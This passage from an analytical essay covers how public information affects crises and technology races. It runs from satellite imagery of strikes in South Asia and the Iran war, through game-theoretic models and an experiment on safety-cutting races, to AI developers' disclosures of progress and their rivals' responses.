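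On 6 March Reuters published satellite photographs of the site. Its report, carried by Onmanorama (2019), said at least six buildings were still standing on 4 March and the scene had barely changed since April 2018. The images came from Planet, a private American company, and showed details as small as 72 centimetres. A separate analysis in The Wire located three impacts between 150 and 200 metres from the edge of the compound. Pakistan's account of the fighting was also unreliable. Williams writes in *Beyond Posturing and Rhetoric* that both countries made a stream of false claims about their successes.

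The photographs did not reopen the crisis, though they could have by taking away an apparent success that India's leaders may have needed in order to stop. ISAS (2019), a paper from a South Asian studies institute in Singapore, reported on 12 March that tensions seemed to have eased over the previous week even though the two governments were still arguing about the strikes. Modi's party won the national election that spring, so voters did not obviously punish him.

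The timing of the photographs probably helped, because they appeared eight days after the strike, when the most dangerous exchanges were over. If they had come out on the evening of 26 February, India might have felt pressure to strike again. The photographs mainly informed Indians and foreigners. Pakistan could see for itself that the buildings were still standing, which may have made restraint easier.

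Criticism of India's claims in 2019 seems to have had a lasting effect on how it presented its next campaign. The Indian Air Force released satellite images of nine of the eleven sites it said it had struck on 10 May 2025, and commercial images confirmed damage at most of the air bases. This made official claims more honest. It might also give a government a reason to choose targets where damage will be visible from space, though there is no evidence that India did so. Survey experiments have found that commercial satellite images can shift public support for leaders, so governments have good reason to care what the images show.

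### Satellite images in the war with Iran

Planet now runs more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land once a day. Journalists have used its pictures to follow troop movements, check videos of air strikes and track ships that conceal their position. In 2026, while the US was itself at war, the pictures began to contradict the US government's claims.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Two days later CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details. According to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), satellite pictures also helped several outlets show that the United States had probably hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing about 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this, but GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’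 Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) cites later news reports that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion.

Planet then restricted its service in stages. On 6 March it began holding back new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for four days. On 10 March it lengthened the delay to two weeks, according to *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026). On 4 April it began withholding images of the region indefinitely, releasing them only case by case. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet was complying with a request the US government had made to all satellite imagery providers.

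Vantor, the other large American supplier, also limited access, but said Washington had not explicitly asked it to. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, Vantor promised not to delay images for the journalists in its news programme, but said it had never given news outlets pictures of American or allied forces. Vantor would therefore not have supplied the pictures most likely to embarrass Washington even without the new limits.

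SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet restored its Middle East service in July. By November the Trump administration was again pressing companies to withhold detailed images of conflict zones, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). In early December *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), from the Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il, reported that companies were limiting coverage of the Middle East. US officials and members of Congress feared that Iran was using the images to target American bases.

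That fear is the main argument for the restrictions, and it is a serious one. A fresh photograph of a base shows where aircraft are parked and whether the last attack hit anything. Ukraine has also arranged for satellite companies to limit images of its territory, because it feared that Russia would exploit them. But the fear justifies a delay much better than an indefinite halt. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem, and guessed that embarrassment explained the restrictions beyond that.

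Iran also had its own satellite images, and several outlets reported that it received targeting data from Russia and pictures from China. In May, CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company. US officials may have based their later worries on newer information, but they haven't said publicly what it is.

Journalists got round part of the blackout, and their work shows its drawbacks. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the *Washington Post* worked out where 128 images published by Iranian state-affiliated media had been taken, and checked 109 of them against lower-resolution pictures from a European satellite programme. The *Post* documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Iran already knew about much of this damage, so the restrictions had mostly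 kept it from the American public. They also let Iran choose many of the pictures that reporters started from. In older Planet images, the *Post* found ten damaged or destroyed structures that were not in Iran's selection.

Whether hiding such damage calms a conflict is harder to judge. Americans who don't know how badly their bases have suffered may be less likely to demand revenge, which would leave a president freer to stop, as Debs and Weiss's model suggests. But they also cannot weigh the burdens of continuing, as Kant expected citizens to do. The investigator Benjamin Strick argues that outside checking matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while governments are still contesting what happened. A false claim or an accurate photograph is also most likely to affect a decision to retaliate during those hours. None of the reporting shows that an image changed such a decision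 in this war.

The US government may find it harder to impose a blackout on satellite images in future. Under US licences, it can order a company to stop releasing images, but it has never formally used this power. When it changed the rules in 2020, it acknowledged that foreign satellites can supply much of the same data. During the halt, reporters bought pictures from Airbus in France and from sellers in South Korea, Germany and Australia.

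## Models and a laboratory experiment on races for a dangerous technology

Leaders in an international crisis have days to decide what to do, and the main danger is that they will choose war. A race to develop a technology first can last for years. It can also lead to war, since a state that expects to lose may attack before its rival finishes. But a race can end in disaster even without an attack, because going faster can mean taking less care over safety. A hurried laboratory might release a pathogen, for example, or build an AI system that nobody can control.

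Governments in a technology race mostly want to know how far a rival has got, rather than how resolved it is, which is their main concern in a crisis. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the first atomic bomb. Edward Teller, one of the physicists building it for the United States, feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay while the team did more calculations. The team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. The government pressed ahead partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

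Theorists who model such races ask how knowing more about a rival changes the amount of care a developer takes. Their models mostly leave out voters and audience costs.

### Capability, caution and luck

Suppose Arvia and Belmar are both trying to build a powerful new weapon. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state's capability, which represents its money, scientists and equipment, lies between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each state then chooses a safety level from 0 (no care) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows the work, so a state's performance is its capability minus its safety level. The state with the higher performance wins and uses the technology. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the technology has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that harms both states equally.

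If the technology works, a state gets 1 if it wins the race and 1 − *η* if its rival wins, where *η* is the enmity between the two states. If there is a disaster, it gets 0. When enmity is 0.9, a rival's success is worth 0.1 to the state, barely better than a disaster.

The better performer doesn't always win, because research involves luck. If Arvia's performance exceeds Belmar's by *d*, Arvia wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where exp is the exponential function. The number *m*, called decisiveness, sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 wins about 62 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 92 per cent when it is 5, and over 99 per cent when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up some safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

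Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important fission results in open journals. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so greater enmity could explain the change.

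The model compares three situations. In the first, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In the second, each state knows only its own, as is usual when both keep their research secret. In the third, both capabilities are public knowledge.

### Level rivals and distant ones

When capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between the two states. If they are level, each wins half the time. Suppose Arvia lowers its safety level, *s*, by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4, and winning is better than losing by *ηs*. But Arvia would have won half the time anyway, so it loses *ε*/2 from the extra risk of disaster. These effects balance when *s* is 2/(*mη*), so level rivals choose that safety level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. When enmity (*η*) is 0.9 and *m* is 2, they take no risk. When *m* is 10, each chooses a safety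 level of 0.22.

A state that is well ahead can be more careful. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.9 and both states know the gap.

| Arvia's lead in capability | Decisiveness of 5 | Decisiveness of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 53% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 9% |

When capabilities are secret, each state has to judge its chances from its own capability. A strong state expects to win and takes more care, while a weak one cuts corners on safety in the hope of catching up. The danger is greatest when both states are weak.

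Making capabilities public therefore has two opposite effects. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, because the one behind sees little point in taking risks and the one ahead has less need to. Rivals who discover that they are close may cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless decisiveness is high. When *µ* is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge if *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. As decisiveness falls, level rivals quickly become more careful because reducing safety no longer gains them much, while states that know only their own capability change their behaviour more slowly.

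Complete ignorance, in which no state knows any state's capability, including its own, is never more dangerous than each state knowing only its own. With the same values of *µ* and enmity, the chance of disaster under complete ignorance is about 1 per cent when *m* is 5 and 11 per cent when it is 10. This is of little practical use, though, since a state can hardly run a research programme without learning something about how well it is going.

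The model also assumes that only the winner's care matters, but in practice both sides may run dangerous tests during the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care and the race becomes more dangerous. This happens whatever the states know about each other.

### A model in which the better performer always wins

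The idea that knowledge of a rival can be harmful comes from an earlier model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Teams choose between safety and performance, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, but there can be any number of teams, and the one with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives the same results when decisiveness is infinite.

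Armstrong and colleagues call their most surprising result "the curse of too much information". In their model, a higher *µ* means that differences in capability matter more and cutting corners matters less. For two teams, the model gives the following chances of disaster.

| *µ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
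| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The first row shows that public knowledge could be safer than private knowledge even in this model. In the other two rows capability varies more, so two secretive teams are unlikely to both be weak, and the danger under private knowledge falls quickly as *µ* rises. The danger under public knowledge falls more slowly, because one close rival is enough to make the leader hurry.

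Together, the two models suggest that the case against public knowledge is narrower than it first appears. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when *µ* is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier at a decisiveness (*m*) of about 6. With the same values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a chance of disaster of about 49 per cent under either kind of knowledge, so the extra danger from publicity disappears again as decisiveness becomes extreme. It persists only if capability varies more, as in the last two rows of the table.

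In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous when no team knows any team's capability or when every team knows all of them. When each team knows only its own, more teams can make the race safer if capability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners on safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that beyond a critical market size, firms will race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has negative expected value. Knowing more about rivals would not necessarily stop these firms, since they already know that the expected value is negative.

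Theorists also disagree about whether a large gap between rivals is reassuring. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, the answer depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the laggard is. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard will not use a risky technology until it catches up. But a very hostile laggard that is fairly close to the leader will cut corners on safety for a chance at an advantage. In that case, the risk the two states share falls if the laggard catches up. Publishing the leader's progress might then do harm by confirming that the laggard is behind.

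### Missiles, satellites and hidden bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases. One is the missile race of the 1950s, with its imaginary "missile gap". Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the estimates were wrong. By then it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, large gaps are public, and most states without nuclear weapons have not tried to close them. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but decided against a race.

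The other two cases involve smaller gaps. President Eisenhower was in no hurry to launch a satellite until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then gave the American programme priority again, and the United States put a satellite into orbit about four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden. It built its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race.

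These cases show how the model might apply, but they are weak evidence that it is right. Khrushchev lied in public about Soviet capability, and the model doesn't include lies, so the missile race may be better evidence about false signals than about secrecy. It is also doubtful that South Africa had close rivals in the model's sense, since the superpowers already had large nuclear arsenals. Sputnik is better evidence that a public success makes a close rival hurry, but the main cost was money, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less dangerous than many others. Researchers chose the four cases to fit four predictions, so the cases can't show how often the predictions fail.

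### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

Developers may also want to know whether a rival is still working on the technology. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that profit from a technology, where each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. A firm that stops development keeps the profits from what it has already built. While the risk is low, each firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop only if its rival stops too.

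If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both can stop without an agreement. A firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too, so the race never goes beyond a definite point. The firms are in much the same position as the hunters in Jervis's stag hunt.

The result changes if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2 per cent for every month in which either firm is still advancing. If one firm stops and the other notices a month later, the first has accepted one extra month of risk and fallen a month behind. If the other takes two years to notice, the added risk is about 38 per cent and the first firm is two years behind. Fudenberg and Koh show that if detection is slower than a certain speed, both firms may keep advancing forever, which makes disaster certain.

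Fast detection does not always help, however, because each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. Both firms race to disaster if this suspicion is strong enough, and both are likely to stop if it is weak. When it is moderate, making detection somewhat faster can be worse than leaving it unchanged. A firm that was willing to stop at once may now prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, since the proof will arrive soon. Its rival may reason in the same way, in which case neither stops. Stopping first makes sense again only if detection becomes faster still.

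Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a similar choice facing states. Each state can pause work on superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything of economic value) or race and accept an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Near-equal states are the most tempted to race. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each prefers to pause regardless. In some intermediate cases, both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will race while it pauses.

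In this model, certainty also encourages racing. States that are moderately unsure whether superintelligence is possible have more room to pause, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed. Openness can reduce this uncertainty, since a public breakthrough shows a rival both who is ahead and that an approach works. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn that hype about fast, certain progress could make a race more dangerous if states believe it. By contrast, evidence that a rival has really paused would help where lack of trust is the obstacle to a pause.

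### Warnings that give away a lead

A developer may reveal its progress by publishing a safety warning. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the public. The warning helps other people protect themselves. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so a rival that reads the warning also learns that the laboratory may be ahead, and may speed up its own research. Ding's main example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview.

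Like the opposition party in Ramsay's model, the laboratory is addressing two audiences at once. Here, though, it has firm evidence of the danger, so the rival doesn't doubt the warning itself. The rival is unsure only about how advanced the sender is. The example below uses these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| *q*, the chance that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is advanced | 0.6 |
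| *u*, how likely that must seem before the rival thinks speeding up is worthwhile | 0.4 |
| *K*<sub>H</sub>, what an advanced laboratory loses if the rival speeds up | 4 |
| *K*<sub>L</sub>, what a less advanced laboratory loses | 2 |
| *C*, the highest possible cost of preparing a warning | 10 |

The cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The laboratory's return from publishing, *b*, includes any outside reward and its own benefit from a lower risk of accident.

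Suppose *b* is 2.8. If the rival sped up after every warning, an advanced laboratory would lose more than it gained by publishing, so it would stay silent. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. But if the rival never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would publish equally often. A warning would then have a 60 per cent chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, so the rival would want to speed up.

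The result settles in between, with the rival speeding up after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories then publish 8 per cent of their dangerous findings, and the others publish 18 per cent. Of every 1,000 dangerous findings, advanced laboratories make 600 and publish 48, while the others make 400 and publish 72. Advanced laboratories therefore issue 48 of the 120 warnings, or 40 per cent. At exactly that share, the rival does equally well whether or not it speeds up.

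As long as *b* is small enough, the chance that the rival speeds up after a warning is *b*/*b*†, where

*b*† = *K*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*<sub>H</sub> − *K*<sub>L</sub>)/(*q* − *u*).

In this example, *b*† is 5.6. A regulator might try to get more warnings by paying for them. The next table shows what happens if these payments raise *b* from 2.8 to 4.2.

| | Return of 2.8 | Return of 4.2 |
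|---|---|---|
| Dangerous findings that advanced laboratories publish | 8% | 12% |
| Dangerous findings that other laboratories publish | 18% | 27% |
| Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 50% | 75% |

The laboratories publish 50% more warnings, and the rival is also more likely to speed up after each one, so it speeds up 2.25 times as often overall. A regulator who looked only at the warnings would miss this increase, because the mix of laboratories sending them has not changed. In a variant of the model with many rivals whose costs differ, the rivals' belief rises slightly as the reward increases, but the rest of the pattern holds.

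Compulsory warnings would not solve the problem. If every laboratory had to publish its dangerous findings, the rival would estimate a 60 per cent chance that a sender was advanced and would always speed up. Under voluntary reporting, many advanced laboratories stay silent, which makes warnings less alarming to rivals but leaves people unprotected.

### When warnings still make accidents less likely

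Whether a warning reduces the risk of an accident depends on how much it helps people protect themselves and how often the rival speeds up in response. In Ding's illustration, protective measures reduce the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up after a dangerous finding raises it by 4. If the same figures apply to the example above, a warning reduces the risk by 1 point on average when the return is 2.8, because the rival speeds up after half of the warnings, which adds an average of 2 points. The two effects cancel out when the return is 4.2, and warnings would do more harm than good at any higher return. The safest return would be 2.1, at which laboratories publish fewer warnings but rivals speed up after only 37.5 per cent of them.

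Ding proves more generally that if a laboratory gets no outside reward and warns only to avoid an accident that would also hurt it, its voluntary warnings reduce the risk. The laboratory uses resources to prepare the warning and may lose part of its lead, so it would publish only if the protection outweighed the danger from a hurried rival.

This reassurance does not hold if the laboratory gains publicity or customers by publishing, since it might then warn even when warning increases the danger. It also fails if the laboratory's own users get most of the protection while outsiders bear most of the risk from a faster race. A laboratory that cares only about its own losses may also warn too rarely. In that case, a modest reward for warning can make everyone safer, provided it is not so large that rivals start speeding up after most warnings.

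A confidential channel can do better. Suppose laboratories can also report privately to the people who would fix the problem, and that a private report is worth 2.4 to them and a public warning 2.8. Being chased lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 4, so if the rival speeds up after more than 10 per cent of public warnings, the expected loss exceeds the 0.4 gained by warning publicly. Every advanced laboratory would then report privately, and the rival would have no reason to chase a laboratory that warned publicly. The rival can therefore speed up after at most 10 per cent of public warnings.

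The private channel therefore cuts the chance of pursuit after a public warning from 50 to 10 per cent, even though the rival still thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the sender is advanced. Laboratories also report more of their dangerous findings. Advanced laboratories now report 24 per cent, about half of those publicly, and the others report 26 per cent, all publicly. In Ding's own illustration, a private channel cuts pursuit from 60.6 to 8.3 per cent and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

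This works only if the private report stays private and leads to nearly as much protection as a public one. Both conditions are hard to meet if thousands of companies need to repair their software. The model also covers only rivals that could still catch up. If the sender's lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival.

Ding notes that other models of AI races, including the one in Biais, Landier and Vives's 2026 paper on the simple game theory of such races, take as given what rivals can observe. In Ding's model, laboratories decide what to disclose, so how open they are depends on what they expect their rivals to do with the information.

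### A race played for money

Until recently there was little direct evidence about how people behave in races like these. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play one for money, and 340 finished. They played in pairs, with each person acting as a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more in that round. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, and the player in front at the end won a prize worth £2.

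Unsafe moves increased the winner's risk of a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. If the maximum risk was 60 per cent and the winner had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds, the chance of a setback was 30 per cent. Only the winner faced this risk, whereas a disaster in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model harms both sides.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. In the main analysis, however, which covers 338 participants from the second round on, people chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk. The gambling task did not predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han later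 added a version with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, in which people chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

They then looked for other patterns. Such exploration can suggest ideas, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because researchers who examine many patterns will find some by chance. The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. In the simpler statistical models, an opponent's Unsafe choice more than doubled the odds of an Unsafe choice in response, and the effect was statistically significant in all four main models that tested it. But the type of model they had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others, gave a smaller estimate that fell just short of significance, so some of the apparent copying may come from differences between pairs.

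The results are consistent with some people taking risks to catch up, but they don't establish it, and the evidence is weaker than the study's title suggests. In the most detailed model, people were more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind, but this estimate applies only when both players had just chosen Safe, and it was barely significant. It was not significant in a similar model that left out each person's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

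Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of how strategies spread when people imitate those who do well. Two of its four strategies copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. The model reproduces the broad differences between the three levels of risk, although it fits best when much of the behaviour is random. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading AI language models follow more extreme policies than people do in this kind of race.

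The experiment provides little evidence about the effects of openness, because all participants could see their opponent's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. If people copy unsafe moves, hiding those moves might prevent a cycle of retaliation. But it might also lead people to assume their opponent will choose Unsafe, and so choose it themselves from the start. To find out, researchers would need to show the opponent's moves to some pairs and hide them from others. They would also need to separately vary whether players can see each other's progress, since the models suggest that knowing how far ahead a rival is and knowing how carefully it is working can have different effects. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency as one way to reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour, but leave testing it to future experiments.

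## Public disclosures of AI progress and how rivals responded

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players could see every move their opponent made. AI developers know much less about each other. They see what a rival publishes, hear what leaks and guess the rest from its products.

Several times since January 2025, an AI developer has revealed its progress and a rival has made an announcement soon after. This timing is weak evidence that the disclosure caused the announcement, because AI companies announce something almost every week and plan much of it well in advance. Ding recommends comparing a rival's actions with its existing schedule, and distinguishing a real push for capability from a purely defensive step. Outsiders rarely have the schedule, but they sometimes know enough about it to rule out the simplest explanation, that the disclosure prompted the announcement.

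### DeepSeek and the "wake-up call"

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Its scores on several mathematics and coding tests roughly matched those of the best model OpenAI then sold. Anyone could download R1 and read how DeepSeek had trained it, so American companies, investors and officials all had the same evidence.

A week later Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump said the release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", though he welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. David Sacks, his AI adviser, wrote that R1 showed how competitive the AI race would be, and that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 and promised to "pull up some releases". Dario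 Amodei, who runs the American rival Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that limits on selling advanced chips to China now mattered even more.

The dates make some of these responses look less like reactions. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day R1 came out, so Sacks was citing Chinese progress to defend a decision Trump had already made. Three days before the release, Altman had said that OpenAI would ship its next reasoning model, o3-mini, in about two weeks, and it did. He may have brought other releases forward, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

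The fall in Nvidia's share price also doesn't fit well with what had just become public. Much of the alarm concerned DeepSeek's estimate that it had spent only $5.6 million training V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek had published that figure in December and explained that it excluded the cost of earlier research, but many commentators still took it for the cost of the whole project. Amodei thought V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend in costs.

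### A warning and a rumour

Anthropic revealed its progress more selectively on 7 April 2026, when it announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and set up Project Glasswing to help defenders repair their systems. Anthropic privately gave details of unrepaired flaws to the people who could fix them, while the public, including OpenAI, saw the warning and a summary of the model's test scores.

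Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI gave more people access to its own cybersecurity programme for trusted users. But that programme had been running since February, and giving defenders wider access does not mean that OpenAI's research sped up. Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Even if it did, OpenAI might have been responding to the test scores rather than the warning.

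OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of a better-documented case. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. They set a new internal model to work on all the unsolved ones. About 88 hours later, it had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents, working at once, found the proof.

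The rumour was exaggerated. It came from the work of Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI had been trying to catch up with a proof that the two did not have, and learned this only after it had finished and contacted them to propose a joint announcement.

The episode resembles the imaginary missile gap of the 1950s. If Alpöge and Buckmaster had published at once, OpenAI might still have tried the harder problem, but it would not have thought that somebody had beaten it. If nobody had heard anything, OpenAI would have had no rumour to react to. The two mathematicians' partial secrecy gave OpenAI a reason to hurry but withheld the facts that might have shown how far ahead they were.

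The rumour may have affected only the date of the proof. OpenAI gives a second reason for starting when it did, a "step change" in the performance of a model it had been training since 28 August, and a company with a much stronger model would probably have tried it on famous problems before long. OpenAI says that it kept its usual safeguards throughout. The episode is therefore evidence that news of a rival's progress can prompt a company to pursue that rival, but not that the company takes less care as a result.

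It may also make researchers more secretive. As Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) explains, the dispute raised the question of whether researchers can safely use a leading company's tools on unpublished work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

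### How much AI research AI is doing

That same week, OpenAI began publishing a different kind of information, about how far its own researchers rely on AI agents. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

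*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, alongside these figures, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a call for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. A rival could reasonably take the figures and the call together as a warning, an advertisement or both.

OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), updated the figures. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents now completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of jobs that involved writing complex code for running models.

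Two days later METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The paper measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and estimated that they were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

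METR's horizons mostly inform people other than competitors, who can buy and test the same models themselves. A competitor could not easily have obtained OpenAI's figures, which come from inside the company, but would have trouble drawing a firm conclusion from them. OpenAI warns that the amount of code its researchers produce is easy to count but hard to relate to progress, and that its measures of success are still preliminary.

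Anthropic has published comparable measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The similarity could mean that one company was responding to the other, but both were also arguing publicly for a slower pace, which would have given each its own reason to publish.

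OpenAI's September figures also show how hard it would be for outsiders to tell whether a company had slowed down. In August, early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking led OpenAI to confine the model to more secure research systems. Over the next week, the computing power that Astra-class models used in one kind of training fell by 59.2 per cent, while other models' use rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of that drop. These figures imply that total use for that training fell by only about 2 per cent. An outsider who could see only the Astra restrictions would have thought the company had slowed much more than it had. To have the quick detection that lets Fudenberg and Koh's firms stop racing, real companies would need to see each other's total computing use, or something close to it.

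### Answering a disclosure with a disclosure

On 22 November Pachocki published a measure of OpenAI's progress going back to 2022. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admits that publishing it gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent.

The measure concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text. A model cuts text into fragments called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the model's loss on it is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, and a lower value means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing between eight equally likely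 tokens.

Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the plan would require companies to have safeguards in place before each step up.

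Amodei had announced some restraint of his own a few hours earlier. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. OpenAI is unlikely to have developed its proposal in response, because it had only a few hours to do so.

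On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says he is responding "in kind" to Pachocki. This is the clearest response in any of these episodes because Kaplan names the disclosure he is answering. He responded with openness and an offer to collaborate.

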